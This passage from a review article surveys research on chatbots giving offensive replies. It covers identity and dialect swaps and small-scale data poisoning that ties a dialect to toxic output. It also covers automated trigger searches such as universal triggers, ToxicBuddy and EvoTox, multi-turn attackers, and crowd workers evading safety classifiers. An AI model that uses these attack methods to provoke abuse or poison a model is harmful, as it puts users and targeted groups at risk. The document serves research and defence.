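The female or dialect wording received more offensive replies in all four comparisons, by 1 to 4 percentage points. With so many pairs, the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. This is good evidence that a harmless edit can raise the overall rate of offensive replies, not only change which messages get them.

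The effect of the swaps is small compared with the chatbots' usual rates of offensive replies, and smaller than the effect of using different messages. The chatbot that writes replies offended in 36.8% of cases when the messages came from the gender set with male wording and in 26.1% when they came from the dialect set with standard wording, a gap of almost 11 points that the swaps did not cause.

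The dialect result warrants some caution because replacing a few words from a list poorly imitates how people speak. The classifier may also exaggerate the difference if a chatbot answers dialect with dialect, since classifiers can be biased against dialect, as *How AI Fails* (2025) demonstrates with an interactive teaching tool.

Liu and colleagues then retrained the chatbot that writes replies in two ways. The first added copies of the training conversations with the paired words swapped, which reduced the gender gap to 1.5 points and removed the dialect gap. The second made the chatbot's internal representations of paired words more similar. Offence rates were then identical for male and female wording, at 23.0%, and nearly identical for the two dialects, at 18.0%. The chatbot still gave offensive replies at these rates because making it less sensitive to the edits did not remove what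 it had learned from Twitter.

Dataset curation has a more direct effect on the retrieval chatbot, which chose its replies from a list, than on a chatbot that writes its own. The list held 500,000 utterances from the chatbot's training data, so people on Twitter had written every offensive reply it gave. Liu and colleagues point out that developers can fix bias in such a system by removing the bad candidates. No change to the input can then produce a removed reply.

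### Names, identities and dialects in newer chatbots

Swaps had much smaller effects on ChatGPT, at least for stereotypes. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), researchers at OpenAI changed the user's stored name and compared replies to the same request. Another language model judged whether the difference between two replies reinforced a harmful gender stereotype, and the researchers subtracted the differences expected by chance. On random English requests, the resulting rate of harmful stereotypes was below 0.1% of pairs for all the models. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where the older GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% and every other model stayed below 1%.

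Eloundou and colleagues also compared models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from ratings of its replies. The biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards, which suggests that later training can reduce sensitivity to a harmless edit without changing the pretraining data. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis exactly because the company tested its own products on private conversations. The study also counts stereotypes even when neither reply is offensive on its own, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor.

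Swapping the identities in a prompt can greatly change how often models refuse. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) kept jokes the same and changed the identities of the teller and the listener. Models refused jokes told by people from privileged groups up to 67.5% more often, and rated them as up to 1.5 points more harmful on a five-point scale. These results measure refusals and harm ratings, not abuse of the user.

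The evidence on dialect is less reassuring. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, sent GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 everyday messages in ten varieties of English and asked native speakers to rate the replies. The raters scored replies to eight of the varieties 25% worse for demeaning content and 15% worse for condescension than replies to standard American and British English. Human raters can notice a patronising reply that a toxicity score would miss. But the messages were not matched pairs. For instance, the Jamaican examples came from letters and the American ones from Reddit, so differences in subject or style may explain part of the gap.

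Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, used matched sentences in seven regional dialects and standard German. All the models they tested associated the dialect speakers with negative adjectives, and telling a model that someone spoke a dialect had a stronger effect than showing it the dialect. This prejudice could appear in a reply, although the experiment did not count insulting replies. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) counted hateful output and found more of it in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore, for four models. However, the researchers had asked the models for toxic tweets, so the input was not clean.

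Training data can make a model reply much more offensively when only the dialect of a harmless prompt changes. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned two small Llama models on 4,000 ordinary instructions and replies, plus a few examples that paired a prompt in African American English with a toxic, stereotyped reply. They then tested the models on matched inputs in that dialect and in standard English. When these examples made up 1% of the data (about 40), the smaller model's replies to the dialect became markedly more toxic. Its replies to standard English changed comparatively little, so a test in standard English alone could have missed the problem.

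## Experiments that search for inputs leading to offensive replies

The misspellings and word swaps in the previous section were not chosen to provoke offensive replies, and most had little effect on how often chatbots gave them. An adversary, however, can try many inputs and keep the ones that get offensive replies. Researchers have automated this search since at least 2018, mostly to find weaknesses before other people do.

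### What a search maximises

An automatic search needs a number to maximise. The strictest choice is the probability that the model writes one particular reply. A looser choice is the combined probability of a collection of toxic texts. The loosest is a classifier's toxicity score for whatever the model writes, which requires neither a list of replies nor access to the model's probabilities. Looser targets are easier to reach, but a search that maximises a classifier's score may find inoffensive replies that the classifier rates as toxic.

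Early results were mixed. He and Glass (2018) used the strictest kind of target, a list of malicious replies they had written by hand. They searched for inputs that would make dialogue models produce these replies, and rarely succeeded. The models might still have produced other insults, since the search covered only the replies on the list. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used a collection of toxic texts as their target and found short strings of tokens that made GPT-2 produce toxic output. These strings are called universal triggers because one string can work in front of many different inputs. They are meaningless, so no ordinary user would type one, and software can easily recognise them as odd.

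The usual measure of oddness is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the (geometric) average probability that a language model gives each token in a text. Unlikely text therefore has high perplexity. A perplexity of 39 means that the average probability is 1/39, the same as if each token had been one of 39 equally likely options. A search can favour inputs with low perplexity, which makes them read more like ordinary language. These inputs may still be hostile or irrelevant to the conversation, so a researcher who wants polite and relevant ones has to add those constraints separately.

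### One attack in the middle of a conversation

In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022) looked for triggers that would fit into a conversation. They had DialoGPT play both sides of 100 ten-turn conversations. Half started with a sentence on a neutral topic and half with a sentence from Reddit, where the topics were more sensitive. One side played the adversary and attacked on the third turn.

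The study compared three methods of attack. The first searched for a universal trigger, and the second ran the same search with a preference for likely word sequences. In the third, the dialogue model wrote ten candidate turns that suited the conversation so far, and the adversary chose one by its toxicity score. The average perplexity of the attacks, measured with GPT-2, was about 10 million for the first method, 10,000 for the second and 160 for the third, compared with 39 for conversations with no attack. Treating all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens as equally likely would give a perplexity of about 50,000, far lower than the first method's.

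Three crowd workers judged the reply in each attacked conversation, and they rated about 20% of replies toxic for each of the three methods. Making the input look natural therefore did little to reduce the attack's success. But the paper gives no rate of toxic replies for conversations without an attack. At least one of Dinan and colleagues' three tools flagged 9% of DialoGPT's replies to bland messages, so some of the 20% would probably have been toxic without an attack.

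The third method also shows how much the hostility of the input matters, because Mehrabi and colleagues varied which candidate the adversary chose. The scores are from Perspective:

| Candidate chosen | Average score of the attack | Average score of the reply | Highest score of a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most toxic | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| Least toxic of those above a toxicity threshold | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
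| Least toxic | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

More toxic attacks drew more toxic replies. The topic made little difference, and the attacks worked at least as well in conversations that had started neutrally. An "imperceptible" trigger in this experiment is thus a fluent, relevant and usually rude remark. A coherent edit to a polite TopicalChat dialogue would be closer to the last row of the table, where the replies scored about the same as the inputs.

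### Masking the words that provoke

Mehrabi and colleagues also built a defence meant to keep the conversation going. A classifier called Toxic-bert checks the chatbot's reply. If it rates the reply as toxic, one tool identifies the word in the reply that contributed most to that rating, and another identifies the word in the user's message that contributed most to the chatbot producing it. The defence then hides the user's word and the chatbot writes a new reply. This repeats until the classifier no longer rates the reply as toxic.

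This removed every reply that Toxic-bert classified as toxic, which was nearly guaranteed because the process continues until Toxic-bert detects no toxicity. Still, hiding one word was enough in every case for two of the methods and in almost 90% of cases for the universal trigger with more likely wording. Hiding the adversary's original trigger removed only 0% to 77% of toxic replies, depending on the attack, because other words in the message could also cause them.

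Other classifiers provide a better measure of the defence's effect. Mehrabi and colleagues applied one round of it to GPT-2's continuations of 100,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The number of toxic continuations fell by 81% as measured by Toxic-bert, 31% by Perspective and 23% by a safety classifier trained on dialogue. The researchers also tried by hand to get toxic replies from DialoGPT. They succeeded in 10% of cases, and one round of masking cut those successes by 70%.

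Xu and colleagues' proposed defence, changing the subject, also eliminated all replies that Toxic-bert classified as toxic, but human raters found the new subject poorly related to the conversation. They rated masking best for relevance and fluency, although they saw only 27 conversations for each defence. Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that masking may fail when no single word makes a reply toxic. This would include many replies that express contempt politely.

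### From forum posts to a query generator

In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) first measured how chatbots respond to existing posts. They sampled a million posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for hateful content, and a million from four Reddit forums. They sent these to a small version of BlenderBot and to TwitterBot, a larger chatbot fine-tuned on Twitter conversations, and counted a text as toxic if Perspective scored it 0.5 or higher.

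About 8% of BlenderBot's replies to the 4chan posts were toxic. Many of them followed posts that Perspective considered harmless:

| Replies to 4chan posts | BlenderBot (small) | TwitterBot |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies, all posts | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Toxic replies to toxic posts | 11% | 15% |
| Toxic replies to non-toxic posts | 7% | 4% |
| Share of toxic replies that followed a non-toxic post | 62% | 38% |

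The last three rows are calculated from the published counts. The paper describes 5.21% and 2.68% as shares of the toxic responses, but its results show that they are shares of all exchanges. For each chatbot, toxic posts were more likely than non-toxic ones to draw a toxic reply. Most of BlenderBot's toxic replies still came from non-toxic posts, because those made up 72% of the posts.

A "non-toxic" label is also weaker evidence that an input is harmless here than it would be for a TopicalChat conversation. Questions about race, gender and politics were common among the posts that scored below 0.5 but still received toxic replies, and some of them were prejudiced.

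BlenderBot and TwitterBot were pretrained on the same Reddit data, but BlenderBot's fine-tuning data came from crowd workers. BlenderBot gave toxic replies about half as often as TwitterBot to posts from each of the four Reddit forums (1.0% to 2.0%, against 1.9% to 3.6%), but slightly more often to 4chan posts. The politer fine-tuning data may have reduced toxic replies to milder posts but not to hostile ones, although the two models also differ in size.

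Si and colleagues then trained a generator, ToxicBuddy, on the non-toxic 4chan posts that had drawn toxic replies, and used it to write 3,000 new queries for each chatbot. With TwitterBot, the share of exchanges in which a non-toxic query drew a toxic reply rose from 2.7% for the original posts to 23.5% for the generated queries, and to 37.7% after the researchers refined the generator's training data. With the small BlenderBot, the generated queries did worse than the original posts, and the rate fell from 5.2% to 2.7%.

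An adversary may be unable to send a million posts to a chatbot that somebody else runs. The researchers therefore tried the queries developed on TwitterBot against three chatbots that had played no part in the training. The table gives the share of all exchanges in which Perspective rated the query non-toxic and the reply toxic:

| Source of the queries | BlenderBot (medium) | BlenderBot (large) | DialoGPT |
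|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers told not to use offensive language | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| People trying to provoke a chatbot | 2.0% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| ToxicBuddy | 3.3% | 6.7% | 8.3% |
| ToxicBuddy with its best refinement | 4.0% | 10.6% | 10.7% |

The first row is the most relevant to Ghazarian and colleagues' argument. In that row, polite conversation rarely drew toxic replies, even though these chatbots lacked the safety training of later systems. The second row understates how well people can draw out toxic replies, because it leaves out every exchange in which the person's own message was toxic.

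Si and colleagues suggest that DialoGPT did worse than the medium BlenderBot, which is about the same size, because DialoGPT's training data was less safe. But the large BlenderBot was fine-tuned on the same kind of clean data as the medium one, and it still did about as badly as DialoGPT against this generator.

The chatbots also gave offensive replies that contained no profanity. A list of offensive words and phrases matched at most 0.2% of the replies to ToxicBuddy's queries, while Perspective rated up to about 11% of them toxic after a non-toxic query. Filtering the replies with a safety classifier was more effective, reducing the highest rates to 0.5% for the medium BlenderBot, 1.2% for the large one and 3.8% for DialoGPT. However, the filter also blocked some replies that users would have wanted.

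### Five turns of rising hostility

In a conversation, an adversary has several chances to provoke an offensive reply, and earlier turns can influence later ones. In *Understanding Multi-Turn Toxic Behaviors in Open-Domain Chatbots*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a version of DialoGPT on artificial conversations that become steadily more toxic, then had it talk to other chatbots for five turns. Their best version got at least one toxic reply in 67% of 100 conversations with the small BlenderBot, 65% with the large DialoGPT and 34% with the large BlenderBot.

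The 67% rate is per five-turn conversation and includes replies to openly hostile messages. If every turn carried the same independent risk, that would be about 20% per reply. Only 11% of the same conversations contained a toxic reply to a non-toxic message, or about 2% per reply under the same assumption. That is well below ToxicBuddy's best results, so the 67% mostly reflects hostile messages and multiple turns.

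Offensive messages written by crowd workers, sent five at a time, drew a toxic reply from the small BlenderBot in 76% of conversations, more than the trained attacker did. Against the large BlenderBot, the trained attacker succeeded in 34% of conversations and the crowd workers' messages in 24%. Ordinary polite dialogue led to a toxic reply in 0% to 2% of conversations across the three chatbots.

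Chen and colleagues emphasise context. They collected 205 opening messages from conversations that had turned toxic and found that only 37 drew a toxic reply when sent alone. They conclude that tests of single messages miss 82% of the dangerous ones. This is probably too strong. The four increasingly hostile messages that followed each opening may have provoked the toxic replies. DialoGPT's replies are also partly random, so an opening that can draw a toxic reply may not do so in a single test. Sending each opening several times, both alone and followed by harmless messages, would separate these explanations.

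The paper cites some independent support for an effect of context. In an experiment with Gopher, a large DeepMind model, offensive replies early in a dialogue tended to lead to more offensive replies later. The mixture theorem would also predict this, since hostile text raises the odds of the bad part whichever speaker wrote it.

### Whether the classifier was fooled

These experiments differ in how easily a search could have succeeded by misleading the classifier. The risk is low for Mehrabi and colleagues, because their adversary scored only its own candidate turns and never used a classifier's score for the chatbot's reply. When it chose turns using Toxic-bert alone, the two other classifiers still detected toxic replies at comparable rates. The human ratings of about 20% were also close to Perspective's result.

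The risk is greater for ToxicBuddy, because Perspective was used both to select the training posts and to score the results. Three of the researchers labelled 950 queries and replies by hand. A majority of the three judged 53% of the sentences that Perspective flagged to be toxic, and Perspective flagged 64% of the sentences that a majority judged toxic. If these figures held for the replies alone, the false alarms and misses would nearly cancel, and a measured rate of 10.6% would become about 9%. The overall rates may therefore be roughly right, even though almost half of the individual successes are doubtful, such as a published example in which BlenderBot merely calls itself a sucker.

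Chen and colleagues also rely on Perspective, and justify this by its 92.9% agreement with the labels that Si and colleagues collected. Together with the 53% and the 64%, that figure implies that only about 8% of the labelled sentences were toxic, so a tool that never flagged anything would have agreed with the labels almost as often, about 92% of the time.

### Searches against larger models

BlenderBot and DialoGPT are small by present standards, with between 90 million and 2.7 billion parameters. In *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025), Corbo, Bancale and colleagues tested four larger models with safety training: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 13B and DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Their tool, EvoTox, uses a second language model to reword a question repeatedly and keeps the versions whose replies Perspective scores as most toxic. It needs only the tested model's replies, so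 it could also test a commercial chatbot.

The researchers ran 100 searches for each pairing of models, with 50 attempts per search. In every pairing, EvoTox had a better than 90% chance of reaching a higher score than the same number of harmful questions picked at random, so the number of attempts alone doesn't explain its higher scores.

The paper reports toxicity scores instead of an attack success rate. In preliminary runs, the average score levelled off at around 0.35, which Si and colleagues would have counted as non-toxic. Thirty psychologists and psychotherapists judged samples of the replies much more severely. On a scale from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic), they gave an average of 1.6 to replies to the original questions and 4.5 to replies to the reworded ones. Because the search maximised Perspective's score, it could have found replies that only Perspective scored as toxic,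 but these ratings are good evidence that it did not. However, the sample was only 60 replies, all the raters were Western European, and some may have reacted to dangerous content as well as to insults.

The reworded questions were fluent, only slightly less so than the originals in a separate test with 81 people. But they were unlike ordinary conversation, because the originals came from a collection of harmful questions and Corbo and colleagues asked the second model to reword them in ways likely to provoke racist, sexist, homophobic or otherwise insulting replies. The experiment therefore shows what a determined adversary can get with natural language, but not whether harmless small talk could have the same effect.

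Among the methods compared, an existing one designed to get around refusals met the fewest refusals, but the replies it obtained were much less toxic than EvoTox's. Getting past a model's refusals is therefore different from making it offensive, and a high success rate in research on such methods does not measure how often a model insults people.

Shelar and Desell (2025), in *ToxSearch*, found that inputs developed on Llama 3.1 8B lost about half of their toxicity on most other models. In *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, Shelar (2026) reported preliminary tests of a version of the search that keeps several groups of inputs going at once. It reached a peak toxicity score of about 0.73, against 0.47 for the earlier method. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) compared ways to form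 such groups and found none reliably better at raising the score. The most successful inputs became more alike in every version.

### What carries over to current chatbots

Triggers that work on one chatbot seem to work less often on others. ToxicBuddy's queries drew toxic replies from three chatbots it had not trained on, but less than half as often as from TwitterBot. Inputs that draw toxic text from a raw language model may rarely do so from a chatbot. When Si and colleagues sent non-toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts to their three test chatbots, at most 0.23% of the replies were toxic. They also tried one of Mehrabi and colleagues' methods on single messages, and a non-toxic input drew a toxic reply in 2% of cases for DialoGPT and in none for the medium BlenderBot. This test was partial because it left out the conversation that the original attack built on and the toxic inputs that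 had worked best.

The search method carries over to new models better, since researchers can rerun it on each one. EvoTox worked on DeepSeek-V3, which is hundreds of times larger than BlenderBot and has had safety training. But Corbo and colleagues tested no closed commercial models, and the newest model in their study dates from March 2025. These experiments don't measure how often the search would succeed on the chatbots that most people use in late 2026, which may also have output filters.

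The rates are the results least likely to apply to other models. The 20% for DialoGPT and the 67% for BlenderBot come from models that lacked the safety training given to later ones, and the EvoTox scores are the highest of 50 attempts. The models choose their words partly at random, so the highest score is partly luck, and the same question might get a milder reply the next time.

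## Crowd workers who try to provoke a chatbot

A person can invent a new approach after noticing that one has stopped working, while an automatic search can only try the kinds of change its designers gave it. Researchers at Facebook paid crowd workers in two studies to attack first a classifier that detects offensive messages and then chatbots.

### Beating a classifier in rounds

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) began with a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They asked workers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier would label safe. A message counted as offensive if it was not "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". After collecting 1,000 such messages, they trained a new classifier on them and repeated the process twice. From the second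 round on, both the original classifier and the newest one had to label a message safe.

In a fourth round, the workers saw part of a polite conversation and had to add an offensive turn. Workers could earn five points per round and had two tries at each point:

| Round | Average points out of 5 | Messages that got past the classifiers | Collected messages with profanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 74% | 2.6% |
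| 2 | 2.56 | 31% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1.60 | 18% | 1.2% |
| 4 (in a conversation) | 2.89 | 77% | 1.6% |

Retraining made the classifier much harder to beat with single messages, though workers still won about a third of the points in round 3. They did better again once they had a conversation to work with. In one example, a speaker mentions that they love to read, and the worker replies that reading the menu doesn't count. The reply is harmless on its own, so a classifier has to read the earlier turns to catch it. (The two figures for round 4 don't fit together. If 77% of messages had got through, two tries per point would have given an average of about 4.7 points.)

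Dinan and colleagues also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier, and trained a comparison classifier on those. They scored classifiers by F1, which combines the share of offensive messages found with the share of flagged messages that are offensive, with a maximum of 100. On test messages from round 3, the comparison classifier scored 14 and the one trained on all three adversarial rounds scored 60. The score of 60 is somewhat inflated because that classifier had trained on other messages from round 3, and nobody ran a fourth round of single messages against it. It also scored lower than the original classifier on Wikipedia comments, at 78 compared with 83.

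The workers who wrote the comparison messages only had to be offensive and could swear freely, yet just 18% of their messages contained a word from a list of obscenities. Among workers who had to get offensive messages past a classifier, the share was below 3%. Annotators read 100 messages of each kind and found that the adversarial ones relied more often on negation (23% against 12%), figurative language (19% against 11%) and knowledge of the world (14% against 8%). People wrote all of these messages, so the study measures how well offensive messages can evade a classifier, but not what a chatbot would write.

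### Fourteen turns with a chatbot

Xu and colleagues applied the same idea to chatbots in 2020. Workers spoke first in each 14-turn conversation and had instructions to talk naturally while trying to draw out an unsafe reply. They marked each reply as safe or unsafe, and for unsafe replies they guessed how much of the population would object: almost nobody, under 10%, under half, or more. Three other workers then checked the labels. The resulting Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data contains 5,784 dialogues with ten chatbots or chatbot versions, and 78,874 utterances in total.

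About 40% of the utterances were offensive, and the chatbots produced about a third of those. The published counts for each chatbot imply that about 24% of all chatbot replies were offensive, while 79% of the dialogues contained at least one offensive reply. These figures are averages over very different chatbots. One, which the researchers had set to be hostile, gave offensive replies 90% of the time.

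Hostile messages drew offensive replies most often, about a third of the time, compared with 12.9% for messages that were themselves safe. Even 12.9% is far above the rate for polite conversation with similar chatbots in other studies, presumably because many of the "safe" messages were probing questions and some followed earlier hostile turns.

Most of the offensive language that the workers used contained no profanity and was mainly hate speech, personal attacks and less explicit offence. This was partly because the researchers changed the instructions. Workers often started by swearing, which added little to the data because existing classifiers detected it easily, so the new instructions suggested open questions about sensitive topics instead. After the change, the odds that a worker's own message was unsafe fell by about 30%. The odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 20% according to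 independent raters, and doubled according to the workers, who were judging their own success. The data therefore show that people can provoke a chatbot without swearing, but not how often they choose to do so outside a study.

The odds of an unsafe reply also rose by about 15% with each utterance, which makes them roughly five times as high at the end of a 14-turn conversation as at the chatbot's first reply. Xu and colleagues think the workers were discovering each chatbot's weaknesses. Another possible cause is the hostile text that had built up in the conversation, which by the mixture theorem would make further hostility more likely even if the worker learned nothing. The analysis can't distinguish between these two explanations.

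### Safeguards under two kinds of test

The same paper compares ways to make a chatbot safer, mostly using the BlenderBot version with 2.7 billion parameters. One way is to add a separate classifier that reads both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If it flags either, the system changes the subject to a randomly chosen harmless topic. Another way is to train the chatbot to change the subject itself. Wherever a classifier flags a message or its reply in the training data, the researchers replace the reply with a change of subject. The trained chatbot then needs no separate classifier.

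They also tried control tokens, which are labels such as "safe" or "calm" attached to each training example. When the chatbot is in use, the operator fixes the label at the desired value. Finally, they had the chatbot build several candidate replies at once and drop any that contained a word on a blocklist.

For the automatic test, each system replied to 2,000 Reddit conversations and a classifier flagged unsafe replies. For the adversarial test, the researchers took 180 recorded dialogues, 30 from each of six chatbots that workers had tried to provoke. Each system wrote a new last reply to every dialogue, and three people judged each reply.

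| System | Replies flagged in the automatic test | Replies people judged acceptable in the adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit pretraining only | 19.3% | 57.2% |
| BlenderBot (adds polite fine-tuning) | 10.0% | 55.0% |
| BlenderBot with blocked words (two lists) | 7.9% and 9.1% | not tested |
| BlenderBot with a "safe" token | 8.0% | not tested |
| BlenderBot with a token for gender-neutral wording | 5.3% | 55.6% |
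| Smaller model, no token | 16.1% | 62.2% |
| Smaller model with a "calm" token | 3.8% | 60.0% |
| BlenderBot with replacement replies, from pretraining on | 0.1% | 68.3% |
| BlenderBot with replacement replies, in fine-tuning only (two versions) | 0.9% and 1.6% | 75.6% and 78.3% |
| BlenderBot with a separate classifier | not tested | 87.2% |
| BlenderBot with a classifier also trained on adversarial dialogues | not tested | 94.4% |

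The first two rows are the closest thing here to a test of Ghazarian and colleagues' reasoning on chatbots. Fine-tuning on ConvAI2, the version of PersonaChat in BlenderBot's training data, and on similar polite datasets roughly halved the share of flagged replies to Reddit conversations. It also cut the share for ConvAI2's own polite conversations from 8.1% to 1.8%. It made no measurable difference with people who had set out to provoke a chatbot, where the gap between 57.2% and 55.0% is four replies out of 180.

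The tokens for calm and gender-neutral wording also brought a large improvement in the automatic test and none in the adversarial one. This is a reason for caution about the safeguards that were tested only automatically: blocked words, the "safe" token and filtering of the pretraining data, which is described below.

Blocking words did little even in the automatic test. It removed every listed word, but the classifier still flagged nearly as many replies, because the chatbot could write offensive sentences with permitted words. Xu and colleagues did not pursue it further. *Just Say No* found something similar in DialoGPT, whose developers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data. Only about 3% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 40% of GPT-3's and 66% of Reddit users'. But DialoGPT still gave offensive replies in 179 of 2,000 threads,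 so the phrase filter seems to have reduced profanity more than offensiveness.

The separate classifier did best in the adversarial test, and training it on the new dialogues raised the share of acceptable replies from 87.2% to 94.4%. In ordinary conversation, the improved system changed the subject in only 0.3% of replies, and people found it about as engaging as plain BlenderBot. Adding a second classifier to avoid topics such as politics and religion raised the share of acceptable replies to 96.6%, but the system then changed the subject in 4.8% of replies in ordinary conversation.

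Replacement replies were less reliable. The version that used them from pretraining onward scored best in the automatic test, largely because it changed the subject after 97% of the Reddit messages. But it did worse than the other two versions when people judged it.

Workers also attacked some of the same systems in live conversations, which give a rough check on these results. BlenderBot gave offensive replies 29% of the time, the two main versions with replacement replies 19% and 24%, and the version with a separate classifier 10%. As in the adversarial test, the separate classifier did best and plain BlenderBot worst, but the two versions with replacement replies swapped ranks. Xu and colleagues warn against relying on these rates because the workers' skill and experience varied during the collection. The system that reached 94.4% was not tested with live workers, because its classifier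 was trained on their earlier conversations. In the 2019 study, people found new ways past a retrained classifier as soon as they could use the context of a conversation, and workers might have done the same here.

### Filtering the pretraining data

The experiments on filtering used smaller models, with 400 million parameters, because pretraining each version from scratch was expensive. The utterance-based filter, which judges single exchanges, kept 70% of the data. The author-based filter, which removes everything by frequent offenders, kept only 30%. A third model had replacement replies in its pretraining data. The table gives the share of replies to Reddit conversations that a classifier flagged:

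| Pretraining data | After pretraining | After polite fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 15.9% | not reported |
| Author-based filter | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| Utterance-based filter | 5.8% | 6.8% |
| Replacement replies | 0.05% | 13.2% |

After pretraining alone, the utterance-based filter was clearly better, although it had removed less than half as much text. Xu and colleagues infer that many people who are mostly civil sometimes write toxic posts, which the author-based filter leaves in. The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning, and the remaining difference, between 6.4% and 6.8%, is small enough to be due to chance.

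The missing figure for an unfiltered, fine-tuned model is important because developers would release a fine-tuned chatbot. If fine-tuning halved the small model's rate, as it did for the large one, the unfiltered version's rate would have been about 8%, and filtering would have lowered it by only a percentage point or two. The experiment therefore can't establish how much filtering adds to polite fine-tuning. The filter and the grader were also similar classifiers with overlapping training data, so they probably missed the same kinds of offensive language, which would make filtering look more effective than it was.

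Surprisingly, polite fine-tuning (last row) raised the flagged share from almost nothing to 13.2%, about twice the rate of the filtered models. The model had learned to change the subject in response to abuse, and the polite conversations did little to reinforce this. When the researchers mixed enough replacement replies into the fine-tuning data, the share fell back to 0.2%. Later training can therefore remove a safeguard built in during pretraining, even when the later data is clean.

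No worker tried to provoke any of the filtered models, and no person judged their replies. The adversarial test supports the claim that pretraining data needs filtering only indirectly. BlenderBot was fine-tuned on clean data but still gave offensive replies when provoked, so it must have kept offensive language from its Reddit pretraining data or picked it up from the user. The test does not show that filtering would have prevented those replies.

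### Whether a model never shown abuse copies it

Xu and colleagues doubt that filtering alone is enough. People are often hostile to chatbots, and a model that has never seen anyone respond to abuse has no example of a good response to follow. Dialogue models often copy their input and tend to agree with the user more than they contradict, so a model without such examples might repeat an insult or endorse it. The researchers repeat the argument in the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), and conclude that it is "insufficient to merely exclude toxic data from training".

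The most direct support is that 6.8% of the filtered model's replies were flagged, compared with 0.2% for the model with replacement replies in both stages of training. Examples of how to respond evidently helped. But these figures don't separate copied insults, agreement and the model's own insults. They also don't show that filtering makes a model worse at handling abuse. On the same Reddit conversations, many of them hostile, the utterance-based filter cut the flagged share from 15.9% to 5.8%.

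The 13.2% is more suggestive, because every reply that this model learned to imitate either had passed the classifier or was a change of subject. The abusive messages it was answering are therefore an obvious source for any abuse it wrote. Other sources are possible, such as offensive replies that the classifier had missed, and some of the flagged replies may have been harmless. A count of the flagged replies that repeated the user's words would have helped to settle this, but the paper doesn't report one.

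In one published example, BlenderBot agrees with a user that old people are gross. It may have learned to agree from its Reddit training data, since Reddit users often agree with offensive comments. That data also contained plenty of abuse, so a lack of exposure to abuse can't explain the reply.

*Just Say No* provides a better test because it measured offence and agreement separately. The researchers fine-tuned DialoGPT on safe replies only and tested it on 500 threads that ended in an offensive comment. According to their classifiers, offensive replies fell from 29.6% to 16.0%, but agreement with the comment rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. When they fine-tuned it on replies that were both safe and neutral, offensive replies fell to 18.2% and agreement to 9.0%. In a separate comparison of 250 threads, human raters found BlenderBot the least offensive of four chatbots, at 13.6%, but the most likely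 to agree, at 26.0%.

These results weakly support the argument that clean training data can leave a chatbot too agreeable. The rise in agreement is barely distinguishable from chance in a sample of 500, and all the models were pretrained on unfiltered or only partly filtered Reddit conversations. Testing a model that was never trained on abuse requires filtering the data before pretraining, as later studies did.

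The 2021 paper includes a second human test, in part to catch chatbots that just repeat the user. It uses 180 comments from the Wikipedia toxicity data, which the researchers call non-adversarial because nobody wrote them to provoke a chatbot. GPT-2 replied safely to 54.4% of them, while DialoGPT, the best system with no added safeguard, did so for 68.3%. Systems with a separate classifier reached about 98%, and the one with replacement replies did best. The researchers again left out a model with filtered pretraining data, the one case that would have tested their argument.

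### Workers, conversations and labels

Paid workers fall somewhere between ordinary users and the most determined adversaries. Their instructions were to provoke the chatbot, and 42% of the dialogues contain at least three unsafe messages or probing questions from the worker. Workers who succeeded in their first conversation were also more likely to take on further conversations, so the data over-represents people who are good at the task. The rates are therefore much higher than they would be in everyday use. However, Xu and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that one in ten conversations with a chatbot may include unprovoked abuse from the user.

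The rates may be too low for a persistent adversary. The odds of an unsafe reply were still rising when the conversations ended at 14 turns, and someone outside the study could continue or start again with what they had learned. The adversarial test is also easier on the systems because each one supplies only the last reply in a recorded dialogue. The worker was trying to provoke whichever chatbot they were talking to at the time, and can't adapt to the replies of the system being tested.

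The sample size also limits how precisely the best systems can be compared. A score of 94.4% means ten failures in 180, which is compatible with a true failure rate between about 3% and 10%. The chatbots are all from 2020 or earlier and lack the later training on human ratings that current ones receive, so BlenderBot's 55.0% and the improved system's 94.4% are weak evidence of how a chatbot in use today would perform.

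The labels are uncertain as well. Agreement between annotators was 0.53 on whether an utterance was offensive and 0.41 on the type of offence, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All the annotators were English speakers in the United States, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that labels based on consensus may miss what offends a minority. Some of the recorded failures are mild. When a user asked BlenderBot whether it had a least favourite country, it replied that it lived in the US and hated it there.

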